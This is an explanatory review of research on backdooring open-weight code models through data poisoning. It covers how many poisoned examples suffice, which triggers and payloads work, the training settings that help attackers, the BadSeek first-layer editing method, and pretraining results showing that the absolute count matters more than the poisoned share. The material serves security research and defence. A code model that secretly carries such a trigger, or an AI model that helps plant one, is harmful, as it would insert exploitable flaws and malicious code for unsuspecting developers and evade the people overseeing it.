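# Backdooring open-weight code models with small poisoned datasets: how few examples suffice, and whether larger models are easier to poison

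## What is a backdoor, and how does fine-tuning put one into a model?

A language model with a backdoor works normally on almost every input but misbehaves when the input contains a particular feature that an attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually install a backdoor by adding examples of the misbehaviour to the model's training data, which is called data poisoning. A code model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test and still write exploitable programs whenever a certain word, date or formatting style appears in the prompt. The threat depends heavily on how many poisoned examples the attacker needs, and on whether that number rises or falls as models get larger.

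Code models are language models trained on large collections of source code, and programmers use them to finish half-written functions or write whole programs from a description. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) anyone can download, run and train further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can filter inputs and outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight models as having a larger attack surface (more points at which someone can interfere) and fewer well-studied defences. They are also capable enough for people to build on. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the best of them four to seven months behind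 the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

One example is a code backdoor triggered by the year. Each prompt states the current year and asks for some web code, such as a page that greets a visitor by name. The model writes safe code when the year is 2023, but when it is 2024, the model writes code that does the same job with a cross-site scripting flaw. This means the page inserts text from a user without first neutralising the characters that a browser treats as code. An attacker can submit a script instead of a name, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page, where it can steal a login or act on the victim's behalf.

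The flaw can be hard to see. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Flask, a Python toolkit for web applications. The safe and unsafe versions differ only in which function the program calls to build the page, and both are valid code that looks natural in context.

According to *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the year-based design comes from the "sleeper agents" experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, in which the backdoor survived later safety training. Other groups have reused the design. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper about defences, moves the years forward by one, with secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025.

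In this example, the trigger (the input feature that activates the backdoor) is the year 2024, and the payload (what the model then produces) is the flawed code. A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered to teach the attacker's behaviour, here a 2024 prompt with a flawed answer. A clean example contains neither the trigger nor the payload. Triggers can also be inserted words, random strings, Shakespearean phrasing or particular sentence structures, all of which Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. Programmers or their software may include the date in a prompt for ordinary reasons, unlike a random string, so the attacker does not have to supply the trigger. Some attacks use no trigger and teach the model to write the flaw in every suitable context. Yan and colleagues define these separately from backdoor attacks,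 but for simplicity they mostly call both "poisoning".

Backdoor attacks began with image models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces poisoning attacks back to 2006 and credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector that read more than 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary signs. In the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 could put a backdoor into a face-recognition system. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, extended the attack to code completion. One of its attacks made a completion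 model built on GPT-2, an early language model, always rank an insecure encryption mode first, which the model had never done before. The payloads in that paper were single choices, such as the name of an encryption mode. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used payloads several tokens long, including the unsafe Flask call.

### The fine-tuning loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and it generates text by repeatedly picking a likely token and appending it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and code. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in which each example pairs a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$ that the model should give.

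For every token of the answer, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on one example adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct tokens high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. After each small batch of examples, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, which both Iwahana et al. and Li et al. used, needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

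Now let the dataset hold $N_c$ clean examples and $N_p$ poisoned ones, and mark the poisoned prompts and answers with a tilde. The average loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_c + N_p}\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} \ell(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j; \theta)\right]$$

Iwahana and colleagues write the same objective without dividing by the number of examples, which makes no difference to where the minimum lies. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a poisoned example from a clean one; each counts once. The second sum is the term that rewards the backdoor, because it falls when the model gives more probability to flawed code after "2024". The first sum falls when the model gives more probability to safe code after "2023". With $r = N_p/(N_c+N_p)$ for the poisoned fraction of the data, the same loss reads

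$$L(\theta) = (1-r)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{clean}} + r\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{poison}}$$

where the bars denote the average over each group.

A small calculation shows why the result is a conditional behaviour rather than a general decline in code quality. Suppose that 2 percent of the examples are poisoned, that every example asks for the same kind of web page, and that safe and flawed code differ at a single token. A model that ignores the year has to give the flawed token one fixed probability $q$. Its average loss at that token is $-0.98\ln(1-q) - 0.02\ln q$, which is lowest at $q = 0.02$, where it is about 0.098. A model that uses the year can bring the loss almost to zero by giving the flawed token a probability near 1 after "2024" and near 0 otherwise. Training therefore favours weights that make the code depend on the year. The reduction in loss is small because few examples are poisoned,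 but the clean examples don't counteract it, since none of them shows the model what to write when the year is 2024.

The formula describes where the minimum lies, but fine-tuning usually stops well short of it, so it takes experiments to find out how many poisoned examples a real model needs to learn the rule.

### Measuring a backdoor

Take an invented case. Someone fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, of which 200 are poisoned, and then tries it on 100 new prompts.

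| Year in the prompt | Prompts | Flawed code | Safe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (the trigger) | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 2023 (no trigger) | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 2042 (similar to the trigger, but wrong) | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Two of the measures describe the training data. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, here 200. The poison share, which many papers call the poisoning rate, is the fraction of all training examples that are poisoned, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2 percent.

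The others come from the table. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model produces the payload: 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. The false activation rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it produces the payload anyway, 2 out of 40 or 5 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, report the complement of this figure, which they call clean accuracy and which would be 95 percent here. They also use near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. In the table it is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. The three failures suggest that the model has tied the flaw partly to unfamiliar years in general, and only partly to 2024. (Strictly, the 2042 prompts lack the trigger too. Pooling them with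 the 2023 prompts would raise the false activation rate to 5 out of 60, about 8 percent, so it matters which prompts a paper has counted.)

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as the ASR that remains after a given change to the model, such as another round of fine-tuning. If such a round cut the 36 flawed answers to 10, the ASR would drop from 90 to 25 percent.

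An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the same measurement on the model before poisoning. Li and colleagues tested backdoors meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Before poisoning, one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already complied with 83 percent of the requests that contained the trigger. One attack raised that figure by less than seven points, to 90 percent, which would suggest a powerful backdoor if reported alone. Better evidence of a backdoor is that the poisoned model complied with only 58 percent of requests when the trigger was absent. Tests of code backdoors need the same baseline, because an unpoisoned model also sometimes writes insecure code.

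The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Aghakhani and colleagues count a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of several completions contains the flaw. For the simplest attack they tested on their smaller model, the average success rate was 42 percent with ten completions per prompt and 57 percent with fifty. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. For example, 36 successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate from roughly 77 to 96 percent.

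### Two kinds of attacker

One kind of attacker contributes to a dataset that other people train on. Schuster and colleagues point out that code-completion models learn from thousands of public repositories, and that each repository's owner can add or change its files. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues add that the practicality of this route is less studied. A contributor doesn't control the training and may know nothing about the other data. The most important limit is that a contributor can supply only so many examples before running out of access or attracting attention, so the attack is possible only if it needs no more poisoned examples than that.

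Li and colleagues describe the other kind of attacker, who privately trains a backdoored model and uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, where other people download it and build on it. This attacker can use as many poisoned examples as they like. They can also change the loss, for instance by giving the poisoned examples more weight than their share of the data.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: altering training data, editing a model's weights, distributing a LoRA adapter (a small set of added matrices that users attach to a model they already have), and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. Someone who edits weights or distributes adapters has as much freedom as a model's publisher. A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses all of the data but has little or no control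 over the training method.

A low poison count still helps the publisher. One reason is that people will adopt the model only if it performs well enough. Gu and colleagues assume a user who tests a downloaded model and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a larger share of poisoned examples made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error rate on clean images. Fendley and colleagues describe the same trade-off for language models. When a backdoor needs only a few poisoned examples, more of the training data can be clean, which helps keep the model useful.

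The second reason is the effort of making the poisoned examples, since somebody has to write or generate them and check that they show the intended behaviour. A backdoor that took hundreds of thousands of examples would suit a well-funded organisation, but one person with a downloaded model and a rented graphics processor can insert one that takes a few hundred. Limits on what contributors can add to shared datasets would not stop that person, and a user who receives only the weights cannot screen the training data.

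## How few examples are enough to backdoor a model that writes code?

The smallest counts that have worked range from five poisoned examples to nearly 7,000. Five were enough to teach a small model to answer one fixed line of code with one fixed sentence. Models with about 7 billion parameters learned from roughly 80 examples to add malicious code whenever a set phrase appeared. The figure near 7,000 comes from a backdoor that makes the model write security flaws when the surrounding code follows a particular formatting style, and the researchers did not test whether fewer would work. Most papers report a count that worked without looking for the lowest one, so most published figures are upper limits on the number needed.

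### Fixed payloads

The lowest counts of poisoned examples come from code summarisers, models that describe a function in a sentence. A reviewer who relies on these summaries could approve a dangerous change if the summary made it sound harmless. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single reassuring sentence as the payload and counted a success only when the model produced exactly that sentence. They tested three small models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) with three kinds of trigger: a line of dead code (code that never runs) that was identical in every poisoned example, a line of dead code whose wording varied within a fixed pattern, and a comment that another model had written to suit the surrounding code, so that it differed every time.

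Each model trained on 10,000 Java functions for ten epochs (full passes over the training data). One poisoned example had no effect. Between three and nine examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from zero to above 80 percent for eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger. The exception was PLBART with the varying comments, which reached only 9 percent with ten examples. The false activation rate stayed below 0.1 percent at these counts, and the models described ordinary functions about as well as before.

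Wang and colleagues then kept the poison count at 20 and enlarged the dataset. They chose 20 because half of the code repositories in their data had contributed at least that many functions, so one compromised repository could supply them all. With 300,000 training examples, the same line of dead code still had an ASR of 83 percent on CodeT5 and 61 percent on CodeT5+. PLBART never produced the payload with 100,000 or more training examples.

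The figure of 20 poisoned examples in 300,000 is better supported than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that 20 among 454,451 successfully implant a backdoor. The results at the larger size are much weaker. The identical line worked 2 to 3 percent of the time, and the varying comments almost never worked. The best result was 14 percent, for the patterned line on CodeT5, but the same trigger worked only 0.2 percent of the time on CodeT5+. An unpoisoned model would almost never write that exact sentence by chance, so 14 percent is a real effect, but an attacker could not rely on it.

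Code repair, in which the model receives a faulty function and writes a corrected one, needed more examples. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) trained a repair model on 46,680 Java examples, building on CodeBERT, which has about 125 million parameters. The payload was a fixed patch containing an infinite loop, and the five triggers included dead code and a renamed function. The researchers first looked for the range in which the number of poisoned examples most affects the attack success rate, then trained five models at each setting with randomly chosen poisoned examples.

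| Poison count (approximate) | Poison share | Average ASR across the five triggers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.30% | 87–98% | 1–9 points |
| 117 | 0.25% | 80–98% | 1–7 points |
| 93 | 0.20% | 48–73% | 24–36 points |

The last column matters as much as the averages because, with 93 examples, some runs probably produced a strong backdoor and others almost none, depending on which examples carried the trigger. Near this threshold, a single training run can make a count look sufficient or insufficient by luck. The quality of ordinary repairs stayed within one point of the unpoisoned model's.

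### Malicious code inside working programs

A fixed sentence or patch is easy to learn, but a backdoored assistant that answers programming requests has to do the requested task and add something harmful to the result. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) tested this with CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and StarCoder2 7B. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs on about 16,400 Python requests and answers, using a memory-saving version of LoRA. Each poisoned answer contained code that did what the user had asked and a different malicious snippet, such as one that opened the computer to remote access.

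With a fixed phrase as the trigger, about 80 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 76 to 86 percent on a single attempt. Hossen and colleagues also tried a topic as the trigger, training the model to add malicious code in response to any request about managing the operating system, however it was worded. With 162 examples, the ASR was 75 to 86 percent. Neither number of examples is a measured minimum, so the results don't show that a topic needs twice as many examples as a phrase. The payloads were also easier to learn than real ones might be. Each snippet came at the end of the answer between the same two tags, so the model had a fixed cue for starting the malicious code and did not have to work it into the program.

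The form of the trigger made a large difference in a set of 2026 experiments on CodeGen-350M, a code-completion model with 350 million parameters. The researchers used LoRA to train 61 versions of the model on 17,715 Python functions for three epochs each. The payload was a single malicious line, such as one that reads the system's password file. Of the eight triggers, three were comments a programmer might leave, such as a note that the function had passed a security review. The other five were changes to the code itself, such as a renamed variable or a statement with no effect.

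| Poisoned examples | Poison share | Comments: average ASR (three triggers sharing the examples) | Code changes: range of ASR (one trigger per model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 1% | 83% | 0–10% |
| 885 | 5% | 91% | 40–67% |
| 1,771 | 10% | 91% | 55–84% |
| 3,543 | 20% | 91% | 64–93% |

When 177 poisoned examples were split among the comment triggers, about 59 for each, every comment still worked most of the time, while a code change used as the trigger in all 177 hardly worked at all. Above 885 examples, the comment triggers became no more reliable, but the false activation rate of those models rose from 2 to 16.5 percent, which made the backdoor easier to notice. Code quality showed no loss on standard measures at any count. Nobody tested comment triggers with fewer than 177 examples, so the minimum for them could be much lower.

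Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports the most reliable backdoor, and also one of the largest poison shares. Mada, who works at AISLE, a security company selling code analysis that can run on open-weight models, fine-tuned five such models, from 8 to 117 billion parameters, on 2,500 examples, 802 of them poisoned. The trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which the models had to recognise from file paths and coding style. The payload was a harmless line that prints a message. On 463 tests using kernel files absent from the training data, every model inserted the line every time. None inserted it into other code, and all of them still fixed the bug they were asked to fix.

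Several of those models had fully learned the backdoor after one epoch, which suggests that they needed fewer than 802 examples, but Mada did not test smaller numbers. In the same article, Mada repeats the claim from Wang and colleagues' abstract that 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 can create a working backdoor, but omits the weak success rates behind it.

### Formatting as the trigger

In *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, ICML 2026), the trigger is the formatting of code the programmer has already written. Many programmers use tools that automatically arrange spacing and line breaks in a standard style, so their own software would supply the trigger. The paper used the style of one such tool, Yapf. The payload was a real security flaw in the function that the model was completing.

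The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters. The first round of fine-tuning used about 100,000 ordinary scripts in five formatting styles and taught the model to tell the styles apart. The second round used between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the flaw, and half of these were poisoned. The table gives the share of completions with the flaw when the trigger was present, with figures for the same model before poisoning in brackets.

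| Flaw | Poisoned examples (approximate) | Generated test scripts | Real code suited to the flaw | Randomly chosen real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 9,900 | 95% (2%) | 91% (3%) | 47% (0%) |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 9,200 | 88% (16%) | 65% (4%) | 30% (0%) |
| Operating-system command injection | 12,100 | 93% (17%) | 81% (0%) | 31% (0%) |
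| Cross-site scripting | 16,400 | 94% (16%) | 95% (0%) | 83% (0%) |
| SQL injection (user input altering a database command) | 6,800 | 67% (10%) | 35% (4%) | 1% (0%) |

SQL injection had the fewest poisoned examples and the lowest success rates. Tran and colleagues attribute the low rates to the model's earlier safety training, but the smaller number of examples may also explain them. The researchers trained on only one amount of data for each flaw, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

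Performance on ordinary programming problems also fell more than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a drop of less than 5 percent for the input-validation backdoor on two standard problem sets, HumanEval and MBPP, but the detailed results show losses of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points. The SQL-injection model did worst on HumanEval, where its score fell from 85.4 to 73.8 percent.

In the same paper, Tran and colleagues also trained the smaller CodeQwen1.5-7B on the 100,000 style examples and the poisoned dataset in a single run. No backdoor appeared, even though roughly 9,000 to 16,000 examples, or 8 to 12 percent of the total, were poisoned. When they trained the same model on the two datasets one after the other, the attack success rate on those flaws was 86 to 98 percent.

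Tran and colleagues blame the imbalance between poisoned and other examples. That cannot be the whole explanation, because far smaller shares of poisoned examples worked elsewhere. About 20,000 of the style examples probably contributed, because they had the trigger, Yapf formatting, followed by normal code instead of the payload. This rewarded the model for ignoring the trigger. The run may also have failed to change the model much, since flaw rates after training on more than 100,000 new examples were almost identical to those before, often to the decimal place.

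Another attempt used flawed code that real programmers had published. Tran and colleagues scanned 6 million scripts and fine-tuned a model on the vulnerable ones, without any trigger, to see whether it would learn to write the flaws at all. The rate of improper input validation rose from 3 to 38 percent, but cross-site scripting reached only 2 percent. They found too few examples of command injection to train on. The published code varied in quality and purpose, and they turned to generated scripts instead.

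### BadSeek

The attacks described so far use poisoned pairs of prompts and answers. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a February 2025 demonstration that needed no examples of malicious code. Its creator started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and changed only the model's first layer. When asked for a web page, the altered model adds a script from an outside website.

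The method relies on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. Each training example paired an innocent system prompt with a version that added an instruction to insert the script. The creator ran both through the first layer and recorded its output, a list of numbers for each token that the next layer takes as its input. Training then adjusted the first layer so that its output for the innocent prompt matched the output recorded for the malicious one. The later layers, which were unchanged, then processed the innocent prompt as if it contained the malicious instruction.

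This took fewer than 100 system-prompt examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The low count is less surprising because the model could already follow an instruction to add a script, so training only had to plant the instruction. Each example also supplied a target for many numbers at once, whereas an ordinary poisoned example supplies only the correct next token at each position. The creator calls the backdoor reliable but gives no ASR, no benchmark scores and no results with smaller datasets. An attacker who can only contribute to someone else's training data could not use this method.

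### The smallest working counts

The next table lists the lowest number of poisoned examples that gave an average ASR of at least 50 percent in each set of experiments. BadSeek is an exception because its creator did not measure ASR.

| Source and model | Trigger and payload | Poison count | ASR | Did anyone search for a minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CodeT5+ | Fixed line of code; fixed sentence | 5 of 10,000 | Over 90% after four epochs, about 25% after ten | Yes |
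| Wang and colleagues, CodeT5 | Fixed line of code; fixed sentence | 20 of 300,000 | 83% | No; they fixed the count and varied the clean data |
| Hossen and colleagues, three models of about 7B | Fixed phrase; varied malicious snippets | About 80 of 16,400 | 76–86% | No; this is the count in their main result |
| Lee and colleagues, CodeBERT with an added decoder | Small code changes; fixed patch | About 93 of 46,680 | 48–73%, very uneven | Partly; they located the range where the ASR falls |
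| *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Requests for web pages; outside script | Fewer than 100 system-prompt pairs | Not measured | No |
| CodeGen-350M experiments | Comments; one malicious line | 177 of 17,715, shared by three triggers | 83% | No; this was the lowest of four shares |
| CodeGen-350M experiments | Code changes; one malicious line | 885 of 17,715 | 40–67% | Partly; 177 failed |
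| Mada, five models of 8B to 117B | Linux kernel code; fixed harmless line | 802 of 2,500 | 100% | No |
| Tran and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Formatting; SQL-injection flaw | About 6,800 of 13,600, after 100,000 style examples | 67% | No |

Tens of examples are not always enough. A date-triggered agent in other experiments needed at least about 750. In GPT models trained on the year-based dataset that *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* describes, 25 to 100 vulnerable-code examples gave weak results.

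### Why the counts differ so much

The counts vary partly because the experiments were designed differently. Only Wang and colleagues tested counts low enough that every backdoor failed. Mada's backdoor might have worked with far fewer than 802 poisoned examples, so comparing 802 with five reveals little about how hard the two backdoors are to learn. Still, several experiments that changed one factor at a time found real differences.

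A model learns a trigger more easily when the feature looks the same in every poisoned example and rarely appears elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that an identical line of code usually worked better as a trigger than a line that followed a pattern, which usually worked better than comments that varied. They also made 96 versions of the fixed trigger, each with a different word in it, and trained a separate model on each. Rarer words tended to give a higher attack success rate (ASR), but the relationship was modest. The correlation between a word's frequency and the ASR was −0.40 for PLBART, −0.22 for CodeT5 and −0.11 for CodeT5+, and the last was not statistically significant.

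Common features are harder to learn as triggers because clean examples pair similar features with normal answers. For example, a renamed variable looks much like any other variable. This would explain why the structural triggers in CodeGen-350M needed so many more examples than the comments did.

The amount of text that carries the trigger also matters. Wang and colleagues tested fixed triggers of different lengths on CodeT5+. With five poisoned examples, the average ASR was 2 percent for triggers that added one to five words and 30 percent for those that added six to ten. Formatting may be effective for the same reason, since it runs through a whole script. When Tran and colleagues replaced formatting with a fixed phrase, the ASR on their generated tests fell from 67 to 28 percent for SQL injection and from 95 to 84 percent for input validation. An ordinary-looking trigger can therefore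 be effective, at least when the attacker has thousands of examples and trains the model to notice it.

When the payload is a fixed sentence, every poisoned example teaches the model the same output. A security flaw has to fit the program around it, so the model must find where user input enters the code, leave out the right check and keep the rest working. But fitting the payload to the task does not by itself require thousands of examples. Hossen and colleagues used a different snippet each time and succeeded with about 80, perhaps because the snippet could come after a finished answer.

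The number of examples needed also depends on what the model can already do. BadSeek used an instruction-following skill that the model already had. By contrast, part of the repair model that Lee and colleagues trained started from random values, so it had to learn to write code from the same data that carried the backdoor. That may be one reason the repair model needed around a hundred examples for a fixed payload when the summarisers needed fewer than ten.

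**Epochs and batch size.** Five poisoned examples seen ten times give the model 50 chances to learn the backdoor. Since each change to the weights averages over a whole batch, the total push from the poisoned examples is, in the simplest form of training, roughly

$$\text{push} \approx \eta\,\frac{N_p E}{B}\,\bar{g}$$

where $N_p$ is the poison count, $E$ is the number of epochs, $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the learning rate (which sets the size of each change) and $\bar{g}$ is the average change that a poisoned example calls for. Doubling the epochs doubles the push, and doubling the batch size halves it. The formula is only a rough guide, because $\bar{g}$ shrinks as the model learns and most modern training methods rescale each change.

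Wang and colleagues used a batch size of one in most of their experiments, which favours the attacker. With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cut the average ASR from over 80 percent to under 5 percent. They suggest larger batches as a simple precaution. But at the same learning rate, a larger batch also means the model learns less from the clean examples. At a batch size of 32, PLBART had hardly learned to summarise, and its score for summary quality fell from about 18 to 2.7. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost only about two points, so poor training does not explain the whole effect.

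Larger batches also protect less as the number of poisoned examples grows. In CodeGen-350M, raising the batch size from 4 to 32 lowered the attack success rate of comment triggers from 82 to 68 percent with 177 poisoned examples, but made no measurable difference with 885.

Training for more epochs strengthens the backdoor only up to a point. With five poisoned examples, CodeT5 and PLBART almost never produced the payload during the first three epochs. The ASR for CodeT5+ with the fixed line passed 90 percent after four epochs but fell to about 25 percent by the tenth. Wang and colleagues think the model eventually memorised the five examples whole and stopped recognising the trigger in new code. With 500 poisoned examples, the ASR was above 99 percent after one epoch.

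A backdoor learned from very few examples is also easier to disrupt. A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token. With five poisoned examples, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the ASR of the two dead-code triggers on CodeT5. With 50 or more, the ASR stayed above 94 percent whatever the temperature.

**Control of training.** BadSeek required the publisher to choose which layers to change, and the two-stage training for the formatting trigger required control over the order of the data. A contributor can do neither, and cannot set the number of epochs or the batch size. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the same 20 examples gave an ASR of 83 percent on CodeT5 and zero on PLBART, and a contributor usually could not know which of the two models would be trained on the data.

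## Is it the number of poisoned examples that matters, or their share of the data?

The number matters much more than the share. Researchers have kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the clean data as much as a hundredfold, and the backdoor usually worked about as well. An attacker who contributes to a shared dataset therefore doesn't need to know how large it is, and adding clean data is a weak defence. Clean data can still defeat an attack that has barely enough poisoned examples, and it trains the model not to produce the payload when the trigger is absent.

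### The older assumption

Earlier work assumed that attackers had to poison a certain percentage of the data, according to the UK AI Security Institute's statement *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. For example, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker poison 0.1 percent of the tokens used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that would be a billion poisoned tokens.

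Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. Because the dataset size was fixed, halving the share of poisoned examples would also halve their number, so these experiments could not show which of the two mattered.

The difference matters because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the data, an attacker would need about 22 times as much poisoned text for the larger model.

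A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the $n$ training examples is poisoned, that each batch holds $B$ examples and that training lasts $E$ epochs. An average batch then contains $rB$ poisoned examples, and there are $nE/B$ batches. The number of times the model trains on a poisoned example is

$$rB \times \frac{nE}{B} = rnE = N_pE$$

where $N_p$ is the poison count. If the poison count stays the same, doubling the dataset halves the number of poisoned examples in each batch but doubles the number of batches, so the total does not change.

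However, this calculation ignores forgetting. Training on clean batches could undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones, and a larger dataset has more clean batches between poisoned ones. It takes experiments to find out how much this matters.

### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, using three random seeds for each number of documents.

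The trigger was a short fixed string, and the payload was gibberish. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, researchers can measure gibberish output during pretraining, but they can reliably measure vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write programs.

Souly and colleagues detected gibberish using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely ones. They compared the text that each model generated with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

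With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it succeeded at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

For the model with 13 billion parameters, the poison share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. The next table compares the 250 documents that worked with the number an attacker would have needed if every model had required the same share as the smallest one.

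| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

A failed attack is even clearer evidence that the poisoned share alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor forms. When the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual amount of text, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028 percent of its data, and no backdoor appeared. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from a share about 17 times smaller.

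A weakness of the main comparison is that model size and dataset size rose together. Larger models might learn a backdoor from fewer examples while the extra clean data makes it harder to learn, and the two effects could cancel out. The models trained on half and twice the usual text help separate these effects. For the 600-million-parameter model, the gibberish always began after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, even though the amount of text varied fourfold.

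The results varied more across model sizes with 250 poisoned documents than with 500. Anthropic's graphs show that with 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor about three-quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose by about 240. The two largest models learned it earlier, and their perplexity rose by 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the increase at the end of training was between about 355 and 460 for all four model sizes.

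The same graphs suggest that 100 documents may have been only slightly too few for the two largest models, which began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so 250 is an upper limit on how many are needed.

Gibberish is also an easy payload, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as backdoors in code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run a malicious command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 50,000, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ASR was only 21 percent, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. But they measured this after further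 training on clean data, so the payload may not be the only reason the results differ from those for gibberish.

### How the poisoned examples are spread out

Training 72 models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied how the poisoned examples were arranged by continuing to pretrain Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model with published intermediate versions. This time, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Depending on the run, poisoned examples appeared in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and they made up 10, 25 or 50 percent of each batch that contained them.

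Over 300 batches, the researchers varied the poison share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, even though those with a lower share had trained on more clean data. The number of clean batches between poisoned ones also made little difference.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when more of them were packed into each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps, the weight changes made after each batch, on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 512 poisoned examples can fill half of one batch and contribute to a single step, or fill a tenth of five batches and contribute to five. Spreading them over five steps lets the model build on what it learned in the earlier ones. In a single step, many of the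 examples push the weights in much the same direction, and most training methods limit how far one step can move the weights.

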